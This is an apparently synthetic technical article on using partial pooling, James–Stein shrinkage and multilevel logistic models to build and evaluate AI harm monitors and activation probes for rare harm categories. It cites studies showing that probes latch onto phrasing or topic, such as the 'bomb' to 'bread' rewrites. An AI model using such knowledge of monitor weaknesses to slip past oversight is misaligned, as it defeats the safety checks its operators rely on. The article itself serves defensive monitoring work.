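# Partial pooling for harm monitors on rare categories

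## Why rare kinds of harm are hard to monitor, and three ways to use related data

A harm monitor scores a conversation with an AI system, or the system's internal state, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind runs such monitors on its own model because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably enough.

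Monitors usually follow a written policy that divides unsafe behaviour into harm categories, such as fraud, self-harm or chemical weapons. Some categories have thousands of labelled examples and others have only a handful. Partial pooling is a statistical technique for handling this imbalance. It fits a separate detector for each category, using data from the other categories as well. The data determine how much the other categories influence each detector.

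### A policy with unequal categories

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small classifier for Russian and English conversations. Its policy lists 14 harm categories. Cybercrime has 7,621 training examples, offensive language 6,981 and self-harm 3,742, but politics has only 404 and Nazi propaganda 31. About 80% of the harmful examples have no category label, so they can be used to train a detector for harm in general but not for any one category.

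New categories start with even fewer examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production. It let through requests for help with gambling, a topic missing from its training data. Sangfor's staff examine clusters of similar requests in the traffic and judge whether each cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in usage or noise. Suppose the 14-category policy gains gambling as a fifteenth category in this way, with ten confirmed examples.

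A positive is an example that truly belongs to the category, and a negative is one that does not. Categories can share positives. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents another 14-category policy, which defines fraud as content that enables deception for financial or material gain and includes theft, smuggling and evading the police under illegal activities. Many requests fit both categories. This overlap is one reason to expect that data from related categories could improve a gambling monitor.

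### Probes, text classifiers and their scores

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while it processes a text. In the simplest version, those numbers form one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and the probe averages the vectors into a single vector h(x) for the text x. It then computes

p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

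The vector w holds one weight for each number in h(x), b is an offset, and σ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise the total penalty, which is −log p(x) for each positive and −log(1 − p(x)) for each negative. This is ordinary logistic regression. The monitor raises an alarm when p(x) exceeds a threshold t.

Probes reuse h(x), which the monitored model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

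A text classifier, by contrast, reads the conversation itself. It may be a language model trained for the job or a general-purpose model given the policy as an instruction. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 text-based monitors of both kinds, with 100 harmful test requests in each of 11 categories.

Three measures describe how well a monitor works:

- The detection rate, or recall, is the share of positives that it flags.
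- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- AUC is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking.

AUC does not depend on the alarm threshold, so a monitor with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold where it is used. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose a probe design that averaged an AUC above 0.95 on their development data. When they allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless items, their best probe caught 43% of the cases it should have caught.

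### What ten positives can tell

Suppose the operator keeps all ten gambling requests for testing, and an existing monitor catches eight, for an observed detection rate of 80%. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. A monitor with a true rate at the lower end would catch eight or more of the ten about one time in forty, and a monitor at the upper end would catch eight or fewer about as often. Ten requests are therefore too few to distinguish a monitor that misses half of all gambling requests from one that misses almost none.

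The textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, does worse, giving 55% to 105% for eight out of ten. If the monitor catches all ten, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain, while the exact interval is 69% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small test sets with known true rates and found that textbook intervals contained the truth too rarely. Even with 100 items, a nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's interval, an approximation that gives 49% to 94% for eight out of ten, and they consider the exact interval wider than necessary. Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also support Wilson's interval. With 15 yes-or-no items, it contained the truth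 96% of the time, compared with 69% for bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data.

Narrowing the interval requires more positives. At the same observed rate of 80%, Wilson's interval narrows to 71–87% with 100 positives and to 77–82% with 1,000. All these figures assume independent examples. Ten requests from one cluster of traffic may be near-copies of one another, and so carry less information than ten separate cases.

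Each gambling request held out for testing leaves one fewer of the ten for training, and even a detector trained on all ten may pick up the wrong feature. A linear probe has a weight for each number in h(x), which typically holds thousands. When the weights outnumber the training examples, the probe can fit almost any labelling of them perfectly, so a perfect fit is little evidence that it has learned to detect the harm. The ten requests probably share words about bets and odds, and perhaps they tend to open with "how do I". Either feature separates them from ordinary traffic as well as the harm does.

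Probes have made this mistake even when trained on far more data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that told harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. They then made the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their form, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of the rewritten prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy on two of the datasets recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had largely learned how harmful requests tend to be phrased.

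Probes can also mistake a request's topic for harm. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests each, then tested them on 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same subject. AUC fell from 0.996–0.999 on broad test data to 0.701–0.860 on the pairs. With unchanged thresholds, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the legitimate ones. Probes trained directly on matched pairs could tell the two apart in all three models tested. The models' internal states therefore contained the relevant information, but the probes trained on broad data had not learned to use it.

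The remedy is negatives that closely resemble the harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) builds its training data around such "boundary" prompts, which share a specific harm's topic and vocabulary and differ only in intent. For gambling, these might be questions about betting law or the mathematics of odds. Someone has to write and check these prompts for each category, and a category with ten positives is unlikely to have many of them.

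Ten positives are still of some use for training a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positives for two tasks, detecting spam emails and detecting dishonest answers. Using many negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) instead of only as many as there were positives raised AUC by about 0.05 on average among the five best probes. In the spam task, it also raised detection at a 1% false-positive rate by 9 percentage points. The benefit did not clearly carry over to spam text messages, where AUC rose by 0.012 but detection fell by 3 points. Tyagi and Heimersheim also point out that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. Their result supports using every available negative, but it doesn't show whether a probe trained on ten positives detects the harm or only the topic.

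### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

The operator can treat the gambling category in three ways. The documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistical models, defines all three for success rates, and the definitions also apply to detectors.

No pooling means fitting a separate probe to each category. The gambling probe learns its weights from its own ten positives, without using the 7,621 cybercrime examples. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) does this for 55 subcategories of harm, fitting each probe from ten harmful prompts and a baseline of ten harmless ones. Accuracy was high, but the harmless prompts were general instructions, so a probe could score well by recognising the topic. The main risk with no pooling is sampling noise, because a different ten examples could have produced a quite different probe.

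Complete pooling fits one detector to all harms. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* comes close to this, since the model returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and its developers use the categories only to balance and analyse the data. Pooling makes the parameter estimates less noisy because they are based on nearly 200,000 harmful examples. But pooling also introduces bias, an error that more data from the other categories will not remove. The 31 examples of Nazi propaganda make up less than 0.02% of the harmful training data, so a detector that missed all of them would have almost the same overall accuracy.

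The size of the bias depends on the detector. A large network can treat topics differently even with only one output, but a single linear probe can hardly do so. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* tested a detector on some topics that had no category in the training data. On requests about military conflict and copyright infringement, the detector scored 0.875 and 0.885 on F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. Those scores are respectable given the missing categories, but they were among the four lowest for requests.

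Partial pooling lies between the two. One way to write it is to split the weights of category k into a shared part and a departure:

w_k = w_shared + d_k.

The fit pulls each departure d_k toward zero, and the pull is weaker for categories with more evidence of their own. Cybercrime has plenty, so it ends up with roughly the weights it would have had alone. Gambling has only ten examples, so its weights stay near the shared ones, differing only where those examples clearly support a difference. The strength of the pull depends on the sampling noise in each category and on the between-category spread τ (tau), which measures how much the true values differ from category to category. Pooling is complete when τ is zero and absent when τ is infinite. Partial pooling adds a little bias but removes a lot of noise, and it can go wrong if the rare category is truly unlike the rest.

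Existing monitors often contain such a compromise without estimating any spread. Ovalle and colleagues train one shared network with 14 separate outputs, one for each category. They also limit how many harmful examples from other categories can serve as negatives for each one, so that scores for rare categories do not drift downward. These design choices fix the amount of sharing in advance, as do decisions about the policy itself. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) condenses a public standard of 12 hazards into seven categories and keeps self-harm separate, which leaves that category with little training data. Merging self-harm with a neighbouring category would have supplied more data but blurred the distinction between them.

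### What to pool, and where the shortage lies

Categories can share an alarm threshold as well as the detector's parameters. Ovalle and colleagues set one threshold for all harmful requests, so that the monitor flags at most 5% of safe ones. At that setting it catches 88% of requests about coercive control and 61% of those about chemical weapons. Separate thresholds could make these rates more equal, but a rare category has few examples to set one with. Schwarz placed each threshold so that about 95% of 100 harmful examples scored above it. With ten examples, a threshold set by the same rule would depend almost entirely on the lowest-scoring one.

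The operator can also pool the estimate of how well the monitor works, which leaves the monitor itself unchanged. Iris Content Guard catches 78.6% of harmful requests over all 14 categories. That average is much too high for chemical weapons, where the monitor caught 96 of 157 requests, with a Wilson interval of 53% to 68%. For gambling, it caught eight of ten, which is too small a sample to give a reliable rate, but the overall average may be biased for that category. A partially pooled estimate would combine the two figures, weighing the noise in one against the possible bias in the other.

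Which of these helps depends on what kind of data is scarce, because "rare" has three meanings, and a category can be rare in one sense but not another. For example, Nazi propaganda is rare in the training data of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, but the paper's Russian test set averages 220 harmful items per topic. In that case, the detector may need training data from other categories, but its performance is fairly easy to measure.

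A category can be rare in test data, which makes a monitor's detection rate on it uncertain. Iris Content Guard caught 46 of 48 harmful responses about radiological and nuclear weapons, a rate of 96%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 86% to 99%. The monitor could therefore miss anywhere from one in a hundred such responses to one in seven. Pooling the performance estimate addresses the shortage of test data, but retraining the detector does not.

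Finally, a category can be rare in use even when examples of it are plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues had about 35,000 synthetic prompts seeking information on biological weapons for training and some 6,500 harmful prompts for testing, yet they assume that harmful requests make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. This makes the detector's threshold hard to set, because false alarms can outnumber true ones even at a low false-positive rate. Gambling at Sangfor may be the reverse case, with requests frequent enough to form a visible cluster in the traffic but no labelled examples until someone looked.

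## Shrinkage: how far to move a noisy estimate toward the average

The monitor detected 80% of the ten gambling requests, close to its overall rate of 78.6%. If it had caught only five, the two rates would differ by almost 29 points, and the operator would have to decide how much weight to give each. Shrinkage moves the noisy estimate toward the overall rate, and a formula determines how far.

### The weight on a category's own data

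Let y be the observed detection rate in one category, n the number of positives behind it, and θ (theta) the true rate that an unlimited supply of positives would reveal. Let μ (mu) be the mean of the true rates over all categories. The partially pooled estimate is

estimate = w · y + (1 − w) · μ,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Its error has two parts:

estimate − θ = w · (y − θ) + (1 − w) · (μ − θ).

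The difference y − θ is sampling noise. Its variance is σ²/n, where σ² (sigma squared) is the variance of a single result. For a yes-or-no result with probability p, σ² equals p(1 − p). The difference μ − θ is the category's real departure from the mean, and its variance across categories is τ², the square of the between-category spread. The noise has nothing to do with the departure, so the expected squared error is

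w² · σ²/n + (1 − w)² · τ².

Raising w lets in more noise, and lowering it lets in more bias. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w · σ²/n = (1 − w) · τ², and therefore

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

When τ is zero, w is also zero, which is complete pooling. As τ grows, w approaches 1, which is no pooling. w also rises with the number of positives, so a category with none gets the common mean, and a category with thousands gets almost exactly its own rate.

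Dividing by τ² gives a form that is easier to use: w = n / (n + σ²/τ²). The common mean has the same weight as σ²/τ² positives, so a category with that many positives gives equal weight to its own estimate and the common mean.

The derivation uses only variances. Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, gets the same weight by assuming that both the noise and the true values follow normal distributions. Under that assumption, if μ, τ² and σ² are known, the weighted average is the best estimate of any form.

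In practice, we have to estimate both μ and τ² from the data. The observed rates vary because of both real differences and noise, so their variance is roughly τ² plus the average noise variance. Subtracting that average from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ². If the result is negative, the usual practice is to set τ² to zero and pool completely.

### Stein's result

In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved something stronger and stranger. Take k quantities, each measured once with independent normal noise of the same known variance V. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, and the expected total squared error is then kV. Stein showed that when k is three or more, some other estimator has a lower expected total, whatever the true values are. In 1961 he and Willard James gave a simple formula for one:

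estimate = m + (1 − B) · (y − m), with B = (k − 2) · V / S.

Here m is any value fixed in advance, and S is the sum of the squared distances between the k measurements and m. With k = 2 the formula gives B = 0 and no shrinkage. An analyst with no value in mind can use the average of the measurements as m. Estimating that average uses one degree of freedom, so k − 3 replaces k − 2 and the result needs at least four quantities. B can exceed 1 when the measurements lie very close to m, and capping it at 1 lowers the expected error further.

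Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, work through data on bypass surgery at ten New York hospitals. They scale each hospital's success index so that the noise variance is 1 and the state average is about 0. S is 11.62, so the shrinkage factor B is 8/11.62, or 0.688. The best hospital's index falls from 2.05 to 0.64, and the estimated total squared error falls from 10 to about 4.5. The best hospital probably owes part of its rank to luck. The highest of several noisy measurements tends to exceed the highest true value, and shrinkage corrects for this.

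James and Stein's B plays the same role as 1 − w. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) makes the link explicit. If the true values come from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², the ideal amount of shrinkage is V / (V + τ²), and (k − 2) · V / S equals that quantity on average. So the James–Stein formula is the weight formula with an estimate in place of the unknown τ². In this approach, called empirical Bayes, statisticians estimate the shared distribution from the same data, then use it as though they had known it beforehand.

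### The baseball test

Efron and Morris wanted a case where the truth would later be known. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted exactly 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted each player's batting average for the rest of the season. Because the players had equal numbers of at-bats, their averages were roughly equally noisy, and a mathematical transformation brought the noise variance close to 1. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because an extreme player is a hard case for shrinkage.

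The value of B estimated from the data was 0.791, so each player kept only about a fifth of his distance from the group average. Predicting with each player's own early average gave a total squared error of 17.56 on the transformed scale, compared with 5.01 for shrinkage. Shrinkage was closer for 15 of the 18 players. For Clemente, one of the other three, the early average was .400 and the shrinkage prediction was .290. He hit .346, so the two predictions missed by about the same amount in opposite directions.

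The eighteen players in the earlier test all had the same number of at-bats. Brown ran a much larger test on the 2005 season, using first-half records of 567 batters to predict the second half. He included players with as few as 11 at-bats, so the noise varied greatly from player to player. He scaled the errors so that using each player's own average gave 1.00. Predicting the overall mean for everyone gave 0.85. The weight formula gave 0.59 when Brown estimated τ² by subtracting the noise, as described above, but 0.90 when he estimated it by maximum likelihood, which was worse than predicting the overall mean.

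Brown attributes the gap to the fact that better hitters bat more often. The maximum-likelihood estimate relies mostly on players with many at-bats, whose averages lie close together, so the estimate of τ² is too small and the shrinkage too strong. The weight formula assumes that the amount of data in a category is unrelated to its true rate. An operator who collects more test examples where a monitor is known to be weak would also violate this assumption.

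Most of the remaining differences were between pitchers, who averaged .153, and everyone else, who averaged .255. When Brown analysed the two groups separately, predicting the group's mean for every player did about as well as any form of shrinkage (0.38 for non-pitchers, against 0.36 to 0.40 for shrinkage). Players within a group were so similar that half a season of individual data added almost nothing to the predictions.

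### A worked example: Iris Content Guard

Ovalle and colleagues publish the number of harmful requests in each of 14 categories, which ranges from 87 to 157, and the number that Iris Content Guard caught. These counts are enough to do the calculation for a harm monitor.

The monitor caught 1,162 of 1,479 requests, so the pooled rate p is 78.6% and σ² = 0.786 × 0.214 = 0.168. The heterogeneity statistic Q, the sum of n · (y − p)² / σ² over the categories, tests whether the categories differ by more than noise would explain. If all 14 had the same true rate, Q would average 13, the number of categories minus one, and would exceed 35 less than one time in a thousand. Q is 54.8, so the true rates differ.

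The excess of Q over 13 gives an estimate of τ². With N for the total number of requests,

τ² = σ² · (Q − 13) / (N − Σn²/N) = 0.168 × 41.8 / 1,370 = 0.0051.

The between-category spread τ is the square root of the between-category variance, about 7.2 percentage points. The ratio σ²/τ² is about 33, so the common mean gets as much weight as 33 positive examples. For a category with 90 positives, the weight on its own data is 90/123, or 0.73. For the gambling category, which has ten, it is 10/43, or 0.23.

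| Harm category | Caught / positives | Observed rate | Weight on own data | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 96 / 157 | 61.1% | 0.83 | 64.2% |
| Biological weapons | 106 / 130 | 81.5% | 0.80 | 80.9% |
| Coercive control | 106 / 120 | 88.3% | 0.79 | 86.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 96 / 113 | 85.0% | 0.78 | 83.5% |
| Privacy | 97 / 112 | 86.6% | 0.77 | 84.8% |
| Illegal activities | 84 / 110 | 76.4% | 0.77 | 76.9% |
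| Sexual content | 83 / 96 | 86.5% | 0.75 | 84.5% |
| Violence | 74 / 96 | 77.1% | 0.75 | 77.5% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 72 / 94 | 76.6% | 0.74 | 77.1% |
| Cyber offense | 71 / 93 | 76.3% | 0.74 | 76.9% |
| Self-harm | 70 / 93 | 75.3% | 0.74 | 76.1% |
| Child safety (non-sexual) | 66 / 90 | 73.3% | 0.73 | 74.7% |
| Fraud | 77 / 88 | 87.5% | 0.73 | 85.1% |
| Sex crimes | 64 / 87 | 73.6% | 0.73 | 74.9% |
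| Gambling (hypothetical) | 8 / 10 | 80.0% | 0.23 | 78.9% |

Shrinkage moves the estimates for the 14 real categories by at most about three points, because each has a fair amount of data. Under the model, it reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error from 4.3 points to 3.7 for a category with 90 positives, and from 13.0 points to 6.3 for gambling. Most of the gain for gambling comes from the common mean, which would have a typical error of 7.2 points by itself.

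The gambling estimate barely moves because eight out of ten is close to the average. Five out of ten would have become 72%, and ten out of ten would have become 84%. Pooling changes the uncertainty more, giving a 95% range of about 67% to 91%, compared with 49% to 94% for Wilson's interval on the ten requests alone. The narrower range treats μ and τ as known and assumes that gambling is the same general kind of category as the other 14.

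The estimate of τ depends heavily on one category, chemical weapons, which accounts for just over half of Q. Without it, the pooled rate rises to 80.6%, Q falls to 25 on 12 degrees of freedom, and the spread falls to about 4 points. The common mean then carries as much weight as 94 examples instead of 33, and the weight on gambling's own data drops from 0.23 to 0.10. Fourteen categories are not many for estimating a variance, so an operator should repeat the calculation with each category left out before trusting the result.

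Noise larger than σ²/n would also inflate the estimate of τ. Ovalle and colleagues score each turn of a longer conversation as a separate item, and turns from the same conversation are likely to succeed or fail together. If so, the calculation counts some noise as real differences between categories, and the category estimates should move further toward the average than they do in the table.

For the monitor's results on harmful responses, the same steps give a pooled rate of 93.2%, a spread of only 2.8 points and a common mean that carries as much weight as about 84 examples. The fraud category shows why σ² should come from the pooled rate. The monitor caught all 75 fraudulent responses, so calculating σ² from fraud's own observed rate gives a variance of zero, a weight of 1 on that rate and an estimate of exactly 100%. With the pooled variance, the weight is 0.47 and the estimate is 96.4%.

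### A test on language-model benchmarks

The Iris counts cannot show whether the pooled rates are closer to the truth, because the true rates are unknown. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested pooled estimates against known values. They wanted to estimate a language model's accuracy on a topic from only a few questions. They drew small samples from large question sets, estimated the accuracy on each topic, and compared the estimates with the accuracy on the full set. They repeated this 1,000 times for four open models.

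Their estimator uses the same weight formula, but it shrinks each topic toward a regression prediction instead of a plain average. In practice the prediction was similar to the average, because the information about topics added little and the regression predicted nearly the same accuracy on every topic for a given model. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimate had an average squared error about 30% lower than the topic's own average and about 20% lower than the regression prediction. It mostly followed the regression with 15 questions or fewer, and the topic's own data with more. Its 95% confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, though some contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

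Shrinkage did not always reduce error. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a benchmark with large topics, the average squared error was 0.0016 for the combined estimate, 0.0010 for the topic's own average, and 0.0195 for the regression alone. When every category has plenty of data, there is little noise to remove, and a poor common value can add error even at a low weight.

Detection rates on harmful requests are the same kind of number as accuracy rates on quiz topics, so this is fairly good evidence for pooling performance estimates. It is not direct evidence for or against pooling a detector's weights.

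### What the guarantee covers

Stein's theorem covers the expected total squared error over all the quantities and guarantees nothing about any one of them. Morris and Lysy point out that no such guarantee is possible, because no estimator can beat a single measurement for every possible value of its true mean. James–Stein estimation produces larger errors on some quantities, but smaller errors on the others more than make up for them. With k quantities, Efron and Morris put the worst-case expected squared error for any one of them at about k/4 times its original value, or about 3.5 times for 14 categories.

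If μ and τ are treated as known, the weight formula implies that shrinkage lowers a category's expected squared error only when its true rate lies within √(2τ² + σ²/n) of the common mean. For gambling the limit is about 16 points, so pooling helps if the monitor's true rate is between roughly 62% and 95%. For chemical weapons the limit is about 11 points, so pooling helps only if the true rate is above 68%, but the interval from that category's own data runs from 53% to 68%. Moving the estimate from 61% to 64% therefore probably makes it less accurate, and it makes the monitor look better in a category where a missed request could be very harmful. Efron and Morris also describe a version that caps how far any estimate may move, which belongs with the discussion of unusual categories.

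The total error also counts every category equally. Morris and Lysy ask whether hospital administrators would accept a larger error at one hospital in exchange for a smaller one at another, and they note that the James–Stein guarantee fails if some errors matter much more than others. Similarly, a safety team would hardly accept a worse estimate for chemical weapons in exchange for a better one for offensive language.

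The theorem above requires equal noise, which harm categories rarely have. For example, the noise variance for gambling is about 16 times that for chemical weapons. Morris and Lysy explain that when noise is unequal, keeping the guarantee for every possible set of true values can require "reversed" shrinkage, in which the noisiest estimates move least, whereas an operator wants them to move most. *SureMap* (2024), which introduces a method for measuring a model's performance on subgroups, considers a variant of James–Stein for unequal noise that shrinks all groups by the same proportion. This variant often did worse than complete pooling when samples were small.

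The weight formula, which moves the noisiest estimates most, has a different justification. If the true rates come from a shared distribution with known mean and spread, shrinkage lowers each category's expected error, averaged over the rates that the category might have had. This average error is a reasonable standard for gambling, about which the operator knows little, but a poor one for chemical weapons, where 157 requests already suggest that the category is unusual.

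### Should unrelated quantities inform each other?

Stein's theorem does not require the quantities to have anything in common, and many people find this hard to accept. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss the share of foreign cars in Chicago, an example that Efron and Morris added to their baseball data. Suppose a sample of cars is 40% foreign. The grand mean of this figure and the 18 batting averages is about 27%, and shrinkage pulls the estimate for cars toward it. By the theorem, this lowers the expected total error, even though batting averages are no evidence about cars.

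An analyst who counts domestic cars instead starts from 60% and shrinks that figure toward the batting averages too, so the two car estimates add up to less than 100%. This problem doesn't arise with detection rates as long as the operator uses detection rates for every category or miss rates for every category, because shrinking either set toward its own mean gives the same answer.

The reply to the broader objection is that the theorem holds even though baseball is not evidence about cars. Pulling several estimates toward a common point makes each of them respond less to noise. It also biases them, but with the right amount of shrinkage, the reduction in noise lowers total error by more than the bias raises it. Vassend and colleagues conclude that whether to shrink depends on the goal. Someone who cares about total error has a reason to shrink estimates of even unrelated quantities, while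 someone who cares about each quantity for its own sake has a reason to only if the true values are likely to be close together. They add that a Bayesian who regards the quantities as independent would not combine them, even to reduce total error.

The disagreement matters less in practice because of the size of the benefit. When the true values lie far apart, S is large, B is close to zero and the estimates hardly move. An unrelated quantity therefore does limited harm to the total, but it can remove most of the others' benefit. In the Iris data, for example, the common mean is worth 94 examples without chemical weapons and 33 with it.

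A harm monitor's operator usually cares about individual categories, so pooling is justified only if the categories are really similar. Iris Content Guard's 14 categories are similar in some respects, since they share one network and one alarm threshold. The test requests also share a design, in which Ovalle and colleagues include both clearly harmful requests and harmful ones from a gray area. Ten gambling requests found in a cluster of real traffic would not share that design. They might be more blatant or more evasive than the test requests, so the monitor's true rate on them could be far from 78.6% for reasons unrelated to gambling. Before pooling, the operator would do well to write some gambling requests to the same specification as the rest of the test set.

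## Multilevel models that fit all the detectors together

Shrinking a detection rate adjusts one number per category. A linear probe has thousands of weights and an offset, and a multilevel model shrinks them all together. It fits the detectors for every category at once, so the other categories largely determine the gambling detector, and the ten gambling requests are needed only to correct it.

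### The multilevel detector

As before, each category's weights are a shared part, now written w_0, plus a departure, now written v_k. The score of text x in category k is

p_k(x) = σ((w_0 + v_k) · h(x) + b_0 + c_k),

where b_0 is a shared offset and c_k is the category's own adjustment to it. On its own the split changes nothing, because any set of separate detectors fits this form. What matters is an added assumption about the departures: every entry of v_k comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The entries of w_0 also come from a normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation s, and the adjustments c_k from another with a spread τ_c.

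The offset needs its own spread because it depends heavily on how the operator collected the data. A category with ten positives and 1,750 negatives needs a much lower offset than one with equal numbers of each, regardless of the harm. Moving the offset doesn't affect a category's AUC, but it changes how many texts score above a fixed threshold.

If fraud requests serve as negatives for the gambling detector, the same request is a positive in the fraud data and a negative in the gambling data, so w_0 can no longer represent harm in general. Using only harmless texts as negatives avoids this conflict. The gambling detector will then also respond to some fraud, which is a problem only if the monitor has to name the category.

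### Fitting the model is penalised logistic regression

The logarithm of a normal density with standard deviation τ is −v²/(2τ²) plus a constant. Finding the most probable weights given the data therefore means minimising

L + Σ_k |v_k|²/(2τ²) + |w_0|²/(2s²) + Σ_k c_k²/(2τ_c²),

where L is the usual logistic penalty added up over the examples of all categories, and |v|² is the sum of the squared entries of v. This is ordinary logistic regression with a charge for large weights. The charge for departing from the shared weights is high when τ is small.

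Setting the derivative with respect to v_k to zero shows where a departure comes from:

v_k = τ² · Σ (y − p_k(x)) · h(x).

The sum runs over category k's own examples, with y = 1 for a positive and y = 0 for a negative. A gambling request that the fitted detector scores at 0.95 adds 0.05 of its vector to the sum, while one that scores 0.10 adds 0.90. The departure for gambling therefore comes from the errors that remain on its examples, and it stays small if the shared weights already detect most gambling requests. Cybercrime has far more positives, so its weights can move much further from the shared ones under the same τ.

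The corresponding condition for the shared weights is w_0 = Σ_k w_k / (K + τ²/s²), where w_k = w_0 + v_k and K is the number of categories. So w_0 is the average of the category detectors, pulled slightly toward zero. Gambling and cybercrime count equally in this average, but the gambling detector is so close to w_0 that it hardly shifts the average.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Domain Adaptation* (Finkel and Manning, 2009) illustrates both effects with software that finds names in text. If the word "Nigel" occurs only in British news, the American detector has no evidence about it, and the shared level pulls its weight close to the British one. "Leeds" is normally a place, but in sports pages it is usually a football team, and with enough sports text the sports detector overrides the shared weight. The same holds for a probe. In any direction of h(x) on which the gambling examples have no component,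 the gambling detector uses exactly the shared weight.

The two extremes of τ work as they did for detection rates. When τ is near zero, the penalty on any departure is so large that the weights are completely pooled, although the offsets can still differ. When τ is very large, there is effectively no penalty, so the weights are not pooled.

No pooling runs into a practical difficulty here. Because a probe can fit ten positives perfectly, its weights grow without bound unless something penalises them, so a usable separate detector still needs a pull toward zero. A better way to compare the options is to keep the total variance s² + τ² fixed and vary the share of it that is common to all categories,

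ρ = s² / (s² + τ²).

ρ is the correlation the model assumes between the same weight in two categories before it sees any data. At ρ = 0 the model is a set of separate detectors, each with an ordinary penalty, and at ρ = 1 it is a single detector.

The categories share information only if w_0 is estimated from all of them. Clarkson, Bull and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Active learning for regression in engineering populations*, where they model workpiece roughness as a linear function of distance cut for seven machining tools. Each tool has its own slope and intercept, drawn from a common distribution. If they had fixed the mean and spread of that distribution in advance, the seven fits would have been independent, and data on one tool would not have improved the estimates for another. They also used the model to decide when an inspection was worth its cost, and needed fewer inspections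 than with independent models. A safety team faces a similar choice when it pays reviewers to label traffic.

### The gain at ten positives and at two hundred

Suppose the operator knows w_0 exactly, and a typical category's true weights lie at a squared distance of 1 from it. Suppose also that fitting a category alone on n positives gives weights whose expected squared distance from the truth is 20/n. The weight formula for detection rates then applies to the whole vector, so the best weighted average of w_0 and the category's own fit puts weight n/(n + 20) on the latter.

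| Positives | No pooling | Complete pooling | Partial pooling | Weight on own fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The middle three columns give the expected squared error. With ten positives, partial pooling has a third of the error of a separate detector and two thirds of the error of the shared one. With 200 positives, partial pooling is barely better than a separate detector, and the shared detector has ten times the error of either. The proportional gain over the better of the separate and shared detectors is largest at 20 positives, where noise and real difference are equal.

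These figures are averages over categories. If gambling's true weights lie at a squared distance of 4, twice the typical distance, the partially pooled detector has an expected error of 2.00 at ten positives, the same as a separate detector. At larger distances, pooling increases the expected error.

The figures also assume that the operator uses the right τ. If the operator takes the typical squared distance to be 4 when it is really 1, the weight on the ten positives rises to 0.67 and the expected error to 1.00, which is no better than complete pooling. Taking it to be 0.25 gives an error of 0.81. In this example, too much pooling adds less error than too little, and a rough value of τ still gives part of the benefit.

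With a real probe, the operator has to estimate w_0, the noise is larger in some directions than in others, and an error in the weights matters only if it changes the scores of texts that people send. The example shows how the gain depends on n, but its numbers are not predictions for any monitor.

### The same model as a change to the input

An operator can fit this model without special software by copying the features, as Daumé (2009) does in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*. With two categories, an example with feature vector h becomes (h, h, 0) if it belongs to the first category and (h, 0, h) if it belongs to the second. With K categories, the new vector has K + 1 blocks, one shared by all examples and one for each category. Each example fills the shared block and its own category's block, and the rest are zero. The operator then trains an ordinary classifier on these longer vectors.

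The classifier has weights u_0, u_1, …, u_K on these blocks. The score of an example from category k is u_0 · h + u_k · h = (u_0 + u_k) · h. The ordinary penalty on squared weights is proportional to |u_0|² + Σ_k |u_k|². Setting w_0 = u_0 and v_k = u_k gives the multilevel model with τ = s, as Finkel and Manning show. Copying features therefore fixes ρ at 0.5.

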